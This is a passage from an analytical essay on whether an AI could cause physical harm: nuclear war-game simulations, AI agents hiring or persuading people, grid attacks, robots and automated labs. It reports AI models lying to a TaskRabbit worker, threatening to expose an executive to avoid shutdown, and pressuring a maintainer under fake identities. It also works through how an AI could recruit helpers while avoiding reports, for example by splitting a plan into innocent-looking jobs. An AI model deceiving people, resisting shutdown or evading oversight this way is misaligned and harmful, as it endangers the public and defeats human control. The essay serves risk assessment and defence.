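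The evidence is mixed on whether a short deadline makes all this worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that some studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less.

### The King's College London simulations

What an AI would advise in a nuclear crisis is a separate question from whether people would follow the advice. A February 2026 study from King's College London, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), attracted a lot of attention for its alarming results on the first question. In it, three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games against one another, with 329 turns in total and no human players.

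On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from a list of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither model could see the other's choice until both had chosen.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines strongly affected GPT-5.2, which used tactical weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline.

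All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two came from a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one.

Other rules also pushed towards escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities earned little territory until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so the scoring rewarded a player for using one. In one scenario, the models also read that the side which struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant "total annihilation". This scenario was one of those with a deadline, so the deadline may not explain the whole change in GPT-5.2's behaviour. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the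 wording.

League and Dawson (2026), who work at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They ran a crisis game in which AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. They propose a few hundred runs that would change one thing at a time.

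Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down, so a model trained on it will have learned more about escalating. They also stress that such games produce data about language models, not about how human leaders would behave.

For the argument about physical triggers, the King's College study is evidence only about bad advice, because the models had no launch keys to turn and nobody to persuade. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though he added that such models already advise human strategists.

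AI Frontiers argues that even this worry is overblown, because political leaders are too sure of themselves to follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. That may well be true of a president who asks a chatbot whether to launch, but it is less reassuring when the president reads a briefing that officers prepared with an AI's help, because the advice may then look like the staff's own. If there were time, the president could ask the staff which parts of the briefing they had checked against another source.

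## Recruiting outsiders to do the physical work

Launch crews and plant operators are few, and their employers train them to question odd requests. An AI that could not deceive them might try to recruit outsiders instead. It could pay people, mislead them about the purpose of a job, persuade them, threaten them, or find some who already wanted to help. Researchers have tested persuasion on tens of thousands of people, but most of what they know about threats comes from simulations.

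### Payment

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, advertises itself as a place where AI agents can hire people. An agent can post a job, pick a worker and manage the payment through the site's programming interface, without anyone opening a web page. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 jobs publicly visible on 20 February. About a third (99) had come in through channels meant for software, although a person may have been instructing the software. The median price was $25 per worker. Workers could do most of the jobs from anywhere, and only 14 required them to be at a particular place. One job, posted by an account named "Clawdia", was to hand a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another system posted jobs in which workers phoned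 a public library and sent the answers to a web address, where software collected them.

Some jobs looked like fraud. Eight asked people to open online accounts in bulk or hand over verified financial accounts, and four asked for someone to impersonate another person, for instance in a job interview. None of Mehta and Deshkumar's six categories of abuse involves damaging equipment or hurting anyone, though one job asked workers to find and approach a named person in San Francisco.

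By 31 May the site had more jobs, and *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found that 48.5% of 779 listings involved some action in the physical world. That figure counts any physical action, while the February figure covered only jobs tied to a place, so comparing the two does not show that physical work had grown. The site labelled only 72 of the 779 listings as coming from an agent or bot, and those came from just 20 account names. More than a third of all the listings called for a photograph as proof, which would let an AI check remotely that somebody had done the work.

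Advertising a job is much easier than getting it done. Requesters had cancelled more than half of the listings in the May sample. In February, workers had filled few of the 12,049 places on offer, and 35 of the 37 jobs marked "completed" had no recorded worker. One of the two researchers applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent in a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

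Russian sabotage in Europe is better evidence that strangers will do physical damage for someone who pays them from a distance. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Their organiser, a young Briton, had taken the job from the Russian mercenary group Wagner over the messaging app Telegram, and a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison in 2025. In Poland, a court convicted 14 people in December 2023 of working for a network that Russian intelligence ran largely through Telegram. The early jobs were small, such as putting up leaflets, but later ones included hiding cameras beside railway lines that carried supplies to Ukraine.

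The people who sent these messages did nothing that required a body. They needed money, an account on a messaging app and enough patience to find someone willing. An AI with the same resources could probably have made the same offers.

An AI in the recruiter's place would still not have acted alone, because the men who lit the fire in London knew they were committing arson. Their target was an ordinary warehouse, and a recruit who can get into a warehouse yard at night cannot necessarily get into a control room. Hired amateurs also tend to get caught.

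### Deception about the purpose

In the wide sense, an AI is still acting alone when it gets help from a worker who does not know what the job is for. The best-known early example dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could obtain resources on its own. To get past a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, partly as a joke, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

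People often cite this as an AI hiring a human by itself, but a researcher operated the website on the model's behalf. The model did supply the lie, and the worker, who had asked the right question, had no way to check the answer.

Workers on RentAHuman also had little way of knowing who had hired them or why. The site described the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 jobs in the February sample, including every job posted through a channel for software. Workers see the task but not the plan behind it, so someone paid $10 to photograph a building cannot tell whether the customer is an estate agent or a burglar.

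According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an AI agent in a July 2026 test used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

An AI can also get people to act by reporting something false to an organisation whose job is to respond. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information on a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model was doing a test that required it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam and never forwarded to the police, who first heard of it when Anthropic told them in October.

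This was a mistake in a test rather than an attempt to recruit anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among several kinds of behaviour that it says had minimal real-world impact. The case is still relevant because a believable tip could have sent police officers to question an innocent person at home. A spam filter prevented that here, but it is less clear whether it would have caught a tip written to deceive detectives.

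### Persuasion

Researchers have studied persuasion far more thoroughly than the other routes. In a 2025 experiment, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had about 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models. The set-up they tuned most for persuasion moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI models beat the debaters by a further 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders was clearly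 more persuasive than the AI.

Most of the advantage seems to have come from how quickly and how much the AI wrote. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI that telephones a technician has to speak at roughly human speed, so it might lose much of this advantage, although the experiments did not test voice conversations. The participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they were told was inaccurate.

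The same team tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, its effect on a new decision to donate was no longer detectable. An AI that needed someone's help months later would therefore have to keep talking to them.

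Outside paid surveys, the AI also has to start the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, close to zero. A single open conversation on the subject moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much.

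The secret version failed mainly because there were too few opportunities to bring up the policy. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% of these users still never saw the policy mentioned.

An AI looking for helpers faces the same choice between dropping hints and asking openly. If it only drops hints, it may wait for months. Asking openly is more persuasive, but the other person then knows that somebody wants something and can tell others.

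### Why changing an opinion is easier than getting someone to commit a crime

Moving a slider on a questionnaire carries no risk, and the participant can move it back. Someone who commits a crime for a stranger risks prison. The crime also often takes several steps over days or weeks, which gives the person time to reconsider at each step and gives friends a chance to notice.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that attitudes are a poor guide to action. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models asked people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, with their own names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But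 across versions of the AI, the correlation between changing people's minds and getting them to sign was close to zero.

The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, so the AI was mainly getting people to act on their existing views rather than converting opponents. If the same is true of more serious acts, an AI would have the most success recruiting people who are already angry, desperate or committed to a cause, and little success persuading a contented power-station engineer.

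Signing a petition is legal and takes about a minute. The effect would be smaller for sabotage, but how much smaller is unknown because no ethics board would approve the experiment. The petition result is a rough upper limit on what a short chat with an average person can achieve.

But average effects can also understate the risk. A political campaign needs to persuade thousands of voters, while an AI attempting sabotage may need only one helper. It could fail with 999 people out of 1,000 and still get what it wanted, and that one success would barely change the average effect measured in an experiment.

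### Threats

In 2025, Anthropic tested AI models as email assistants in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies often threatened to expose him, though the scenario left them few other ways to avoid the shutdown. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in its own models.

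There seems to be no confirmed case of an AI, on its own initiative, blackmailing a real person into a physical act. Human criminals do this regularly, and an AI with access to a company's email might find the same kind of compromising material they use.

A job advertisement attracts whoever is willing, and that person is unlikely to have the key to a control room, whereas a blackmailer can start with the person who has the key and look for something to use against them. Blackmail victims have a strong reason to report the threat, though shame or fear may outweigh that reason. Employers can encourage reporting by promising staff that they will not lose their jobs for coming forward.

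### Willing supporters

Some people will help an AI because they like it or find it interesting. In June 2025, four AI agents in a public project called AI Village organised the storytelling event that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, and 23 people came to a park in San Francisco, all knowing that software had invited them. One agent made up a list of 93 contacts, and a human volunteer had to run the event on the day.

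People can do more for an AI out of attachment than out of curiosity. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who were attached to it protested so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. There is no sign that the model requested or organised the protests, and the users acted legally to get something they wanted for themselves.

In the most serious case, the person already had a plan. On Christmas Day 2021, a 19-year-old man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. The chatbot was simple and had no aims of its own, and the man was mentally ill. Still, the case fits the petition experiments, in which AI had the most effect on people who were already leaning towards the act.

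Supporters who understand the plan are in the same position as the crime boss's lieutenants, so an AI that relied on them would not be acting alone.

### Whether a recruit could do skilled work

Most physical triggers take no skill to operate. Anyone can turn a valve or pull out a pin if they can reach it and know which one it is. Other routes to harm require training, so an untrained recruit could help only if the AI could talk them through the work.

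Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a randomised controlled trial (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on a series of biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of the time. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

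This supports the sceptics who say that practical skill is itself an obstacle, but not conclusively. Only nine people finished, which is too few to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. The models also dated from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

An AI would not have to use novices, either. It could try to hire people who already have the skill and give each of them a plausible reason for the work. A trained technician costs more than $25 and is more likely to recognise a suspicious order, so this would exchange a problem of skill for one of deception. (Robots might eventually replace the technician altogether.)

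### How many people an AI would have to ask

Some invented numbers help to show how large-scale recruitment would work. Suppose an AI asks strangers, one after another, to do something plainly criminal, and each of them has a 0.1% chance of agreeing. The chance that all of the first 1,000 refuse is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of finding at least one helper is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The worry that an AI needs only one person is based on how many people it can contact. An AI can write 1,000 messages in very little time, whereas a human recruiter would need weeks.

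Now suppose that 1% of the people approached report it to the police or to the website. Everyone who neither agrees nor reports can be ignored, since nothing happens and the AI moves on. Among the people who do one or the other, reporters outnumber helpers by ten to one, so the chance that a report comes first is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 91%.

On average, one or the other happens after about 91 approaches. An AI that continued to 1,000 approaches would be reported about ten times, so it could hardly keep its search secret.

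The result depends on the ratio of helpers to reporters rather than on how persuasive the AI is overall. That ratio is much higher if the request looks harmless. If 20% of people will photograph a gate or deliver a parcel for money, and only 1 in 10,000 finds the request odd enough to report, there are 2,000 helpers for every reporter. The next table also shows what happens when the plan needs five helpers and a single report would stop it.

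| Request | Agree | Report | One helper before any report | Five helpers before any report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly criminal | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 1 in 161,000 |
| Harmless-looking | 20% | 0.01% | 99.95% | 99.8% |

Splitting a job among several people therefore makes a report more likely if each part still looks criminal, because any of the extra helpers might report it. Splitting works well if each part looks innocent, because no single worker then has anything to report, and only someone who could see all the parts together would notice the plan. The website that lists the jobs is best placed to notice it. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 51 abusive jobs in their sample and only one legitimate job. They warn that a careful poster could reword a request to avoid the rules, and rules applied to one listing at a time would miss a plan spread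 over several.

Splitting a plan among workers can only partly disguise it when a physical trigger is involved, because someone still has to move the part. Workers can photograph the gate and deliver the parcel without suspecting anything, but the person who opens a marked emergency valve can read the label. To hide the purpose of that step, the AI would have to deceive someone on the staff, for instance with a forged work order.

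The number of possible recruits also shrinks at that point. If only 20 people have access to the valve, and they respond like the strangers in the first example, the chance that at least one agrees is about 2%, and the chance that at least one reports the request is about 18%. An AI that can send thousands of messages has only 20 people worth writing to, so restricting access limits its attempts as well as keeping intruders out.

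All of these figures assume that people respond independently and that somebody acts on a report. In practice, one report might lead an employer to warn the whole staff, making the next approach harder, or it might end up in a spam folder. An AI that sent all its messages at once could recruit a helper before anyone read the first report. As the petition experiments suggest, a capable recruiter would not choose people at random. A recruit who agrees may also take the money and not do the work.

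### Whether intelligence can compel anyone

Some sceptics think the idea overestimates what intelligence can achieve. In a 2016 talk, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking was one of the cleverest people alive, but he was almost completely paralysed. If the cat did not want to go, he could not make it move, even if he understood it perfectly. Cegłowski argued that an AI on a server would be in much the same position, because it would have to talk people into doing what it wanted.

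The economist Bryan Caplan has said that even the greatest possible intelligence could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. Other sceptics compare the AI to a brilliant chess player with only half the pieces, because a large enough handicap lets a mediocre opponent win.

The experiments so far support the view that AI models cannot compel people, though they can persuade better than an excellent salesman. The models that beat world-champion debaters did so by making more claims faster, and 52% of the people who opposed a policy before the conversation still did not support it afterwards. People also often persuade others by offering something in return, such as money, status or company, which a clever argument does not provide.

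But Hawking had nurses and assistants, and he could have asked one of them to pick up the cat. He would not have needed any special power over the assistant, who was there to help and would have seen nothing wrong with the request. An AI that pays someone $25 for an errand relies on the same willingness. So the example works against the claim that an AI could control anyone it liked, but it does not rule out an AI finding someone to do a particular job.

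The sceptics have a stronger case when an AI needs the help of particular people. If it needed the two officers on duty in a launch centre, it could not recruit someone more willing instead. Prisons are perhaps the closest everyday comparison. Inmates have years to work on the same few guards, and some inmates are very persuasive, but they hardly ever talk a guard into unlocking the gate. Guards do sometimes smuggle in a phone for money, though, and a prisoner with a phone can make offers to people outside.

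## Machines that act on remote instructions

An AI has to persuade a person to operate a machine that works only by hand, but it can operate a computer-controlled machine itself if it gains control of the computer. Computers already control many valves, breakers, vehicles and laboratory machines, and robots are starting to learn to operate the machines that still need a human hand.

### From a command to a moving part

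A circuit breaker on a power grid is a large switch that can cut off the current in a line. To open one, an operator in a control room clicks on its symbol, and the computer sends a short message to a controller at the substation, perhaps many miles away. The controller switches on a small current that releases a latch, and a spring that a motor wound up earlier throws the breaker's contacts apart. The message supplies almost none of the energy that moves the contacts, because that energy was already stored in the spring.

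A motorized valve works in much the same way. The controller starts a motor, gears turn the valve's stem, and the motor stops when a sensor detects that the valve is fully open.

An operator's click is a physical input, but the controller acts on the message it receives. Many of the message formats that controllers use were designed when only the plant's own equipment could reach the controllers, and they include no check on who sent a message. A program that can send the right message can therefore operate the equipment without a person at either end. Companies had good reason to install remote control, since it saves them from paying someone to attend every breaker, but it also gives software a way to physically operate their equipment.

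### The Aurora test

In 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security and Idaho National Laboratory tested whether manipulating a machine's controls could destroy it. Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack* describes the machine as a 27-ton diesel generator that produced 2.25 megawatts, enough for well over a thousand homes.

The test relied on the fact that a generator has to be in step with the grid before a breaker connects them. The voltage on the American grid rises and falls 60 times a second, and the generator's voltage must rise and fall at the same moments. If each has a peak voltage *V* and the generator is out of step by an angle *δ*, the peak voltage across the open breaker is

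2*V* sin(*δ*/2).

This voltage is zero when the two are in step (*δ* = 0) and reaches 2*V*, twice the normal peak, when they are exactly opposed (*δ* = 180°). Closing the breaker at that point sends a huge current through the generator, and magnetic forces wrench its heavy rotor towards alignment with the grid.

The testers opened the breaker and closed it out of step several times. According to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, this put the generator under high mechanical stress and eventually damaged it. The video shows jolts, flying fragments and smoke. Control Global's *aurora is real and still not being addressed* adds that the diesel engine seized, which destroyed the coupling between engine and generator, and that the whole unit ended up as scrap.

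Control Global also points out that this was not an attack over the internet. Aurora is therefore good evidence that badly timed commands can wreck a machine, but not that an outsider could gain the access needed to send them.

An interlock could have prevented the damage. Many generators have a relay that lets the breaker close only when its two sides are in step. If the relay is a separate device wired into the breaker's closing circuit, a remote command cannot bypass it, just as a computer cannot hold a fuel valve open against a hardwired cut-out. If one digital device both runs the check and takes remote commands, an intruder may be able to switch the check off. Either way, the relay can block only the breaker it is wired to, and Control Global writes that the attack would have worked just as well through breakers elsewhere on the grid.

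### The attack on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had got into the companies' office computers months earlier, through emails with infected attachments, and had stolen the passwords that staff used to reach the control systems. That afternoon they took over the operators' screens. At one company, an operator watched the cursor move by itself as the intruders opened one breaker after another, and could not stop them.

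The intruders also tried to slow the recovery. They overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could no longer close the breakers remotely, and they flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, using controls that still worked without the wrecked equipment. The power was back within about six hours, although the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months. If the companies had removed the hand controls as obsolete, the outage would probably have lasted much longer.

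Hand controls did not prevent the attack, because the breakers also responded to remote commands. A manual step keeps intruders out only if it replaces the remote one. An electricity company that made this change everywhere would have to send out a crew whenever a tree fell on a line, so the change makes more sense for equipment that rarely has to move.

Opening a breaker is also an ordinary operation that does no damage by itself, unlike the closings in the Aurora test. The attackers didn't need much engineering knowledge, because the operators' screens showed them which breaker was which. Stuxnet's developers, by contrast, needed the plant's design schematics.

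People moved the cursor in the 2015 attack, but a year later intruders blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour with a program that could send commands to breakers by itself. Nobody had to do anything more once the program was running, so an AI that launched it would have come very close to acting alone in the strict sense. Employees unwittingly gave the 2015 attackers a little help by opening infected attachments, and an AI that needed the same help would have acted alone only in the wide sense.

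### What AI has contributed to intrusions

Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers. The group had told Claude that the task was defensive security testing. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

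People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching to breaking in. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Some passwords that Claude reported finding did not work, which slowed the attackers. The purpose was spying, and Anthropic did not report any physical effects at the targets.

The case fell far short of an attack on a plant. Breaking into a chemical company's office network does not give anyone control of its valves, and someone who reaches the valves still has to know what to do with them. The case is better evidence about how much labour an attack requires. The Ukrainian intruders spent months on the kind of work that Claude did here, and if AI does most of that work, smaller groups can attempt such an attack. Attackers would also have much less work getting in where controllers are reachable from the internet, and Cheek found thousands of these.

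The people who approved each step also did so by choice. They could have let Claude continue without them, at the risk of more mistakes. So their involvement doesn't show that an intrusion needs people, whereas a locked hand valve can't be opened until someone goes and unlocks it.

### How well robots can use their hands

An AI might use a robot to turn a valve that has no motor. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout.

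OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, the most of any model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

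Pressing piano keys resembles pressing buttons on a control panel, and fitting a part onto a cart is a bit like inserting a key into a lock. On this evidence, the best model could probably work a simple panel in a simulation. Real hardware is harder to operate because parts stick and fingers slip.

Robots with specialised software are already doing some factory work. On 10 November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept with Mercedes-Benz, humanoid robots on production lines in Hungary and Germany picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that Google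 DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or how long they took. Sorting the same few parts at a fixed station is also much easier than dealing with an unfamiliar room.

At Mercedes-Benz, one Google DeepMind model tracked the workflow while another moved a robot's arms and hands. Anthropic found that a similar division of labour helped language models, which mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves but completed real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. An AI trying to get a valve turned would therefore do better with a robot that could already grip things.

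The closest published figures to turning a key or a valve may be those for light bulbs. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that Google DeepMind's previous model unscrewed a bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in 36%. Screwing a bulb in is harder because the robot first has to line up the thread. Turning a key is similar because the robot first has to fit the key into the slot. A valve wheel is already attached to its stem, so turning it is more like unscrewing a bulb, although a stiff valve needs far more force. These figures date from the summer of 2026, and Gasgoo reports that success rates have since risen by 30% to 100%, depending on the task.

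### Whether a robot could do it in a guarded room

Dexterity is only part of the problem. Suppose that reaching and turning a valve takes five steps, such as opening a door, climbing some stairs and removing a cover. If a robot succeeds at each step 61% of the time and gets one try, its chance of completing all five is

0.61⁵ ≈ 8%.

At 96% per step it would be 82%. But a robot in an empty building can usually try again. With three tries at each step, even the less capable robot succeeds at a step with probability 1 − 0.39³ ≈ 94%, and at all five with probability

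0.94⁵ ≈ 73%.

These steps are invented, and the calculation assumes that a failure does no harm and that each try is independent. In practice, a robot that has lost the key cannot try again. Still, allowing retries raises the less capable robot's chances about ninefold. Guards are therefore useful against clumsy robots because a guard who notices one fumbling with a door can switch it off before it retries, just as a coded lock can limit the number of attempts.

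A launch centre is underground, behind a heavy door that the crew opens from inside. A robot would have to get there on a battery that may last only a couple of hours. A launch would take four such robots, in two centres, and they would still lack the unlock code. Robots add very little to the danger, since an AI that had the code would be better off looking for a way to send the command electronically.

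Removing a safety pin from one of the unstaffed missile silos would take one robot rather than four, but the robot would still have to travel to a remote site and get through locks and thick concrete while a security team was on its way.

All of this assumes that the robot has to break in. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry more about robots that are already inside. They compare a hijacked robot to an insider, because its owner has let it in and people there are used to seeing it. Some industrial sites already use four-legged robots to inspect equipment, and such robots can be fitted with an arm that opens doors and turns handles.

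Vermeer and colleagues recommend keeping all robots out of military command centres and the Oval Office, even those that only vacuum the floor. At other sites, they want each robot to have only the abilities its job requires. A robot that reads gauges doesn't need hands, and without them it can't turn a valve, no matter who controls it. No software update can remove this physical limit. But buyers want general-purpose robots because they can do many jobs, and Vermeer and colleagues concede that few restrictions come without an economic cost.

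Their worst case is an AI, or a hostile state using one, that takes over millions of robots at once through a flaw they all share. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and it depends on robots becoming far more common and capable than they are now. An AI recruiting people would have to persuade each one separately, and any of them might report it, whereas identical robots would all accept the same malicious update.

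Robot makers are trying to train their machines to refuse odd requests, much as guards are trained to do. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) describes a new test of whether robots resist unsafe orders disguised as routine tasks. Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of such attempts, up from 82% for an earlier model. Argon is not the model that moved the robots' hands at Mercedes-Benz. If the figure held in practice, an attacker who tried a few hundred disguises could still expect one or two to work. The training also would not stop an intruder who replaced the trained model.

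### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, robotic arms move plates of samples between machines that measure, mix and heat them. Researchers send a list of instructions, sometimes from another country, and get the data back.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting the language model GPT-5 to a laboratory of this kind. They asked GPT-5 to find a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, the laboratory ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After the laboratory had tested more than 36,000 different mixtures, GPT-5 had cut the cost of producing one protein by 40%.

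Software checked that the equipment could carry out each design before it ran. This check did not cover the experiment's purpose. People still prepared the chemicals and loaded and unloaded the machines.

This result weakens the argument that the need for practical skill will keep an AI from doing dangerous biology. Hong and colleagues found that AI gave novices no clear help with laboratory work in 2025, but an AI with an automated laboratory doesn't need a novice to do the work. The GPT-5 result is limited, though, because the model was varying the ingredients in one well-understood reaction on equipment that specialists had set up. That is much simpler than a project in which each step needs a different technique.

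The loading step is a modest physical block. A robot cannot dispense a substance that nobody has put within its reach, so a laboratory can limit what a remote customer could make by controlling what goes onto the machines. Operators can also vet customers and review unusual requests, and many companies that sell made-to-order DNA check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. However, the people who load the machines see only labelled containers. If the labels are wrong, they don't know what they are handling, like the courier with the parcel.

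### Vehicles and drones

In many modern cars, the pedals largely send signals to computers instead of controlling the machinery directly. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a laptop miles away to break into a Jeep through its entertainment system and cut the power to its wheels on a motorway. The driver, a journalist who had agreed to the test, pressed the accelerator with no effect. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

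Operators of driverless cars have since tried to limit what a remote message can do. For instance, when a Waymo car sends a query about how to get past an obstacle, staff can answer it, but the company says the answer is only advice and the car's software still controls the driving. A false answer should therefore do less harm than a false steering command. This limit doesn't protect against someone who alters the driving software itself, which the cars also receive over a network.

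Drones depend even more on remote orders, since nobody is on board to overrule them. When a crew flies an armed drone from a distant base, the trigger is a button on a console, and pressing it only sends a message. The main safeguard on small civilian drones used to be geofencing, software on the drone that keeps it out of forbidden areas such as airports. In January 2025, DJI, the largest manufacturer, replaced most of these restrictions in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, as could an AI in the pilot's place.

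Vermeer and colleagues propose stricter checks for robots, vehicles and drones. The machines would accept wireless messages only from authorised controllers and would install new software only while parked and plugged in at an approved station. Transmitters around refineries and similar sites would send the machines commands to keep away, and the authorities could shut down a malfunctioning machine remotely.

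Requiring a cable for updates is the proposal closest to a physical trigger, because it would stop an intruder from reprogramming a whole fleet on the move. It does not help if the charging station has been compromised. The remote shutdown requires every machine to accept an order from outside, so anyone who could forge that order could stop every ambulance in a city. Vermeer and colleagues want to encrypt this channel, which would make its safety depend on a secret code, as the safety of nuclear missiles does.

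The US government has focused on who makes the machines. In 2026 it moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. A ban would reduce the risk of a manufacturer building in a back door, but an AI could still break into an American robot with weak security and use it just as effectively.

### Which physical triggers still work

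Motors and remote controls have already made many physical triggers obsolete. Wherever an operator has automated a valve or breaker, an AI that can send a valid command can work it without a person's help. A manual control on the same equipment helps only with recovery.

The manual triggers most exposed to robots are ordinary handles, switches and buttons in places where a robot already works and few people go. The keys in a launch centre are much safer because they are protected by guards, distance and a code. A site that relied only on a valve needing a hand was never well protected, since a person with bad intentions could always have turned it. But that person would have had to go to the site, and with a robot there they no longer need to.

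Robots could also weaken mechanical safeguards that no message alone can defeat. A relief valve passes Marszal's hackability test because a computer cannot tighten its spring or block its pipe, but a remotely controlled robot with hands might be able to. Maintenance workers padlock a breaker to keep it from closing while they work on the line, and a robot strong enough to use bolt cutters could remove the padlock.

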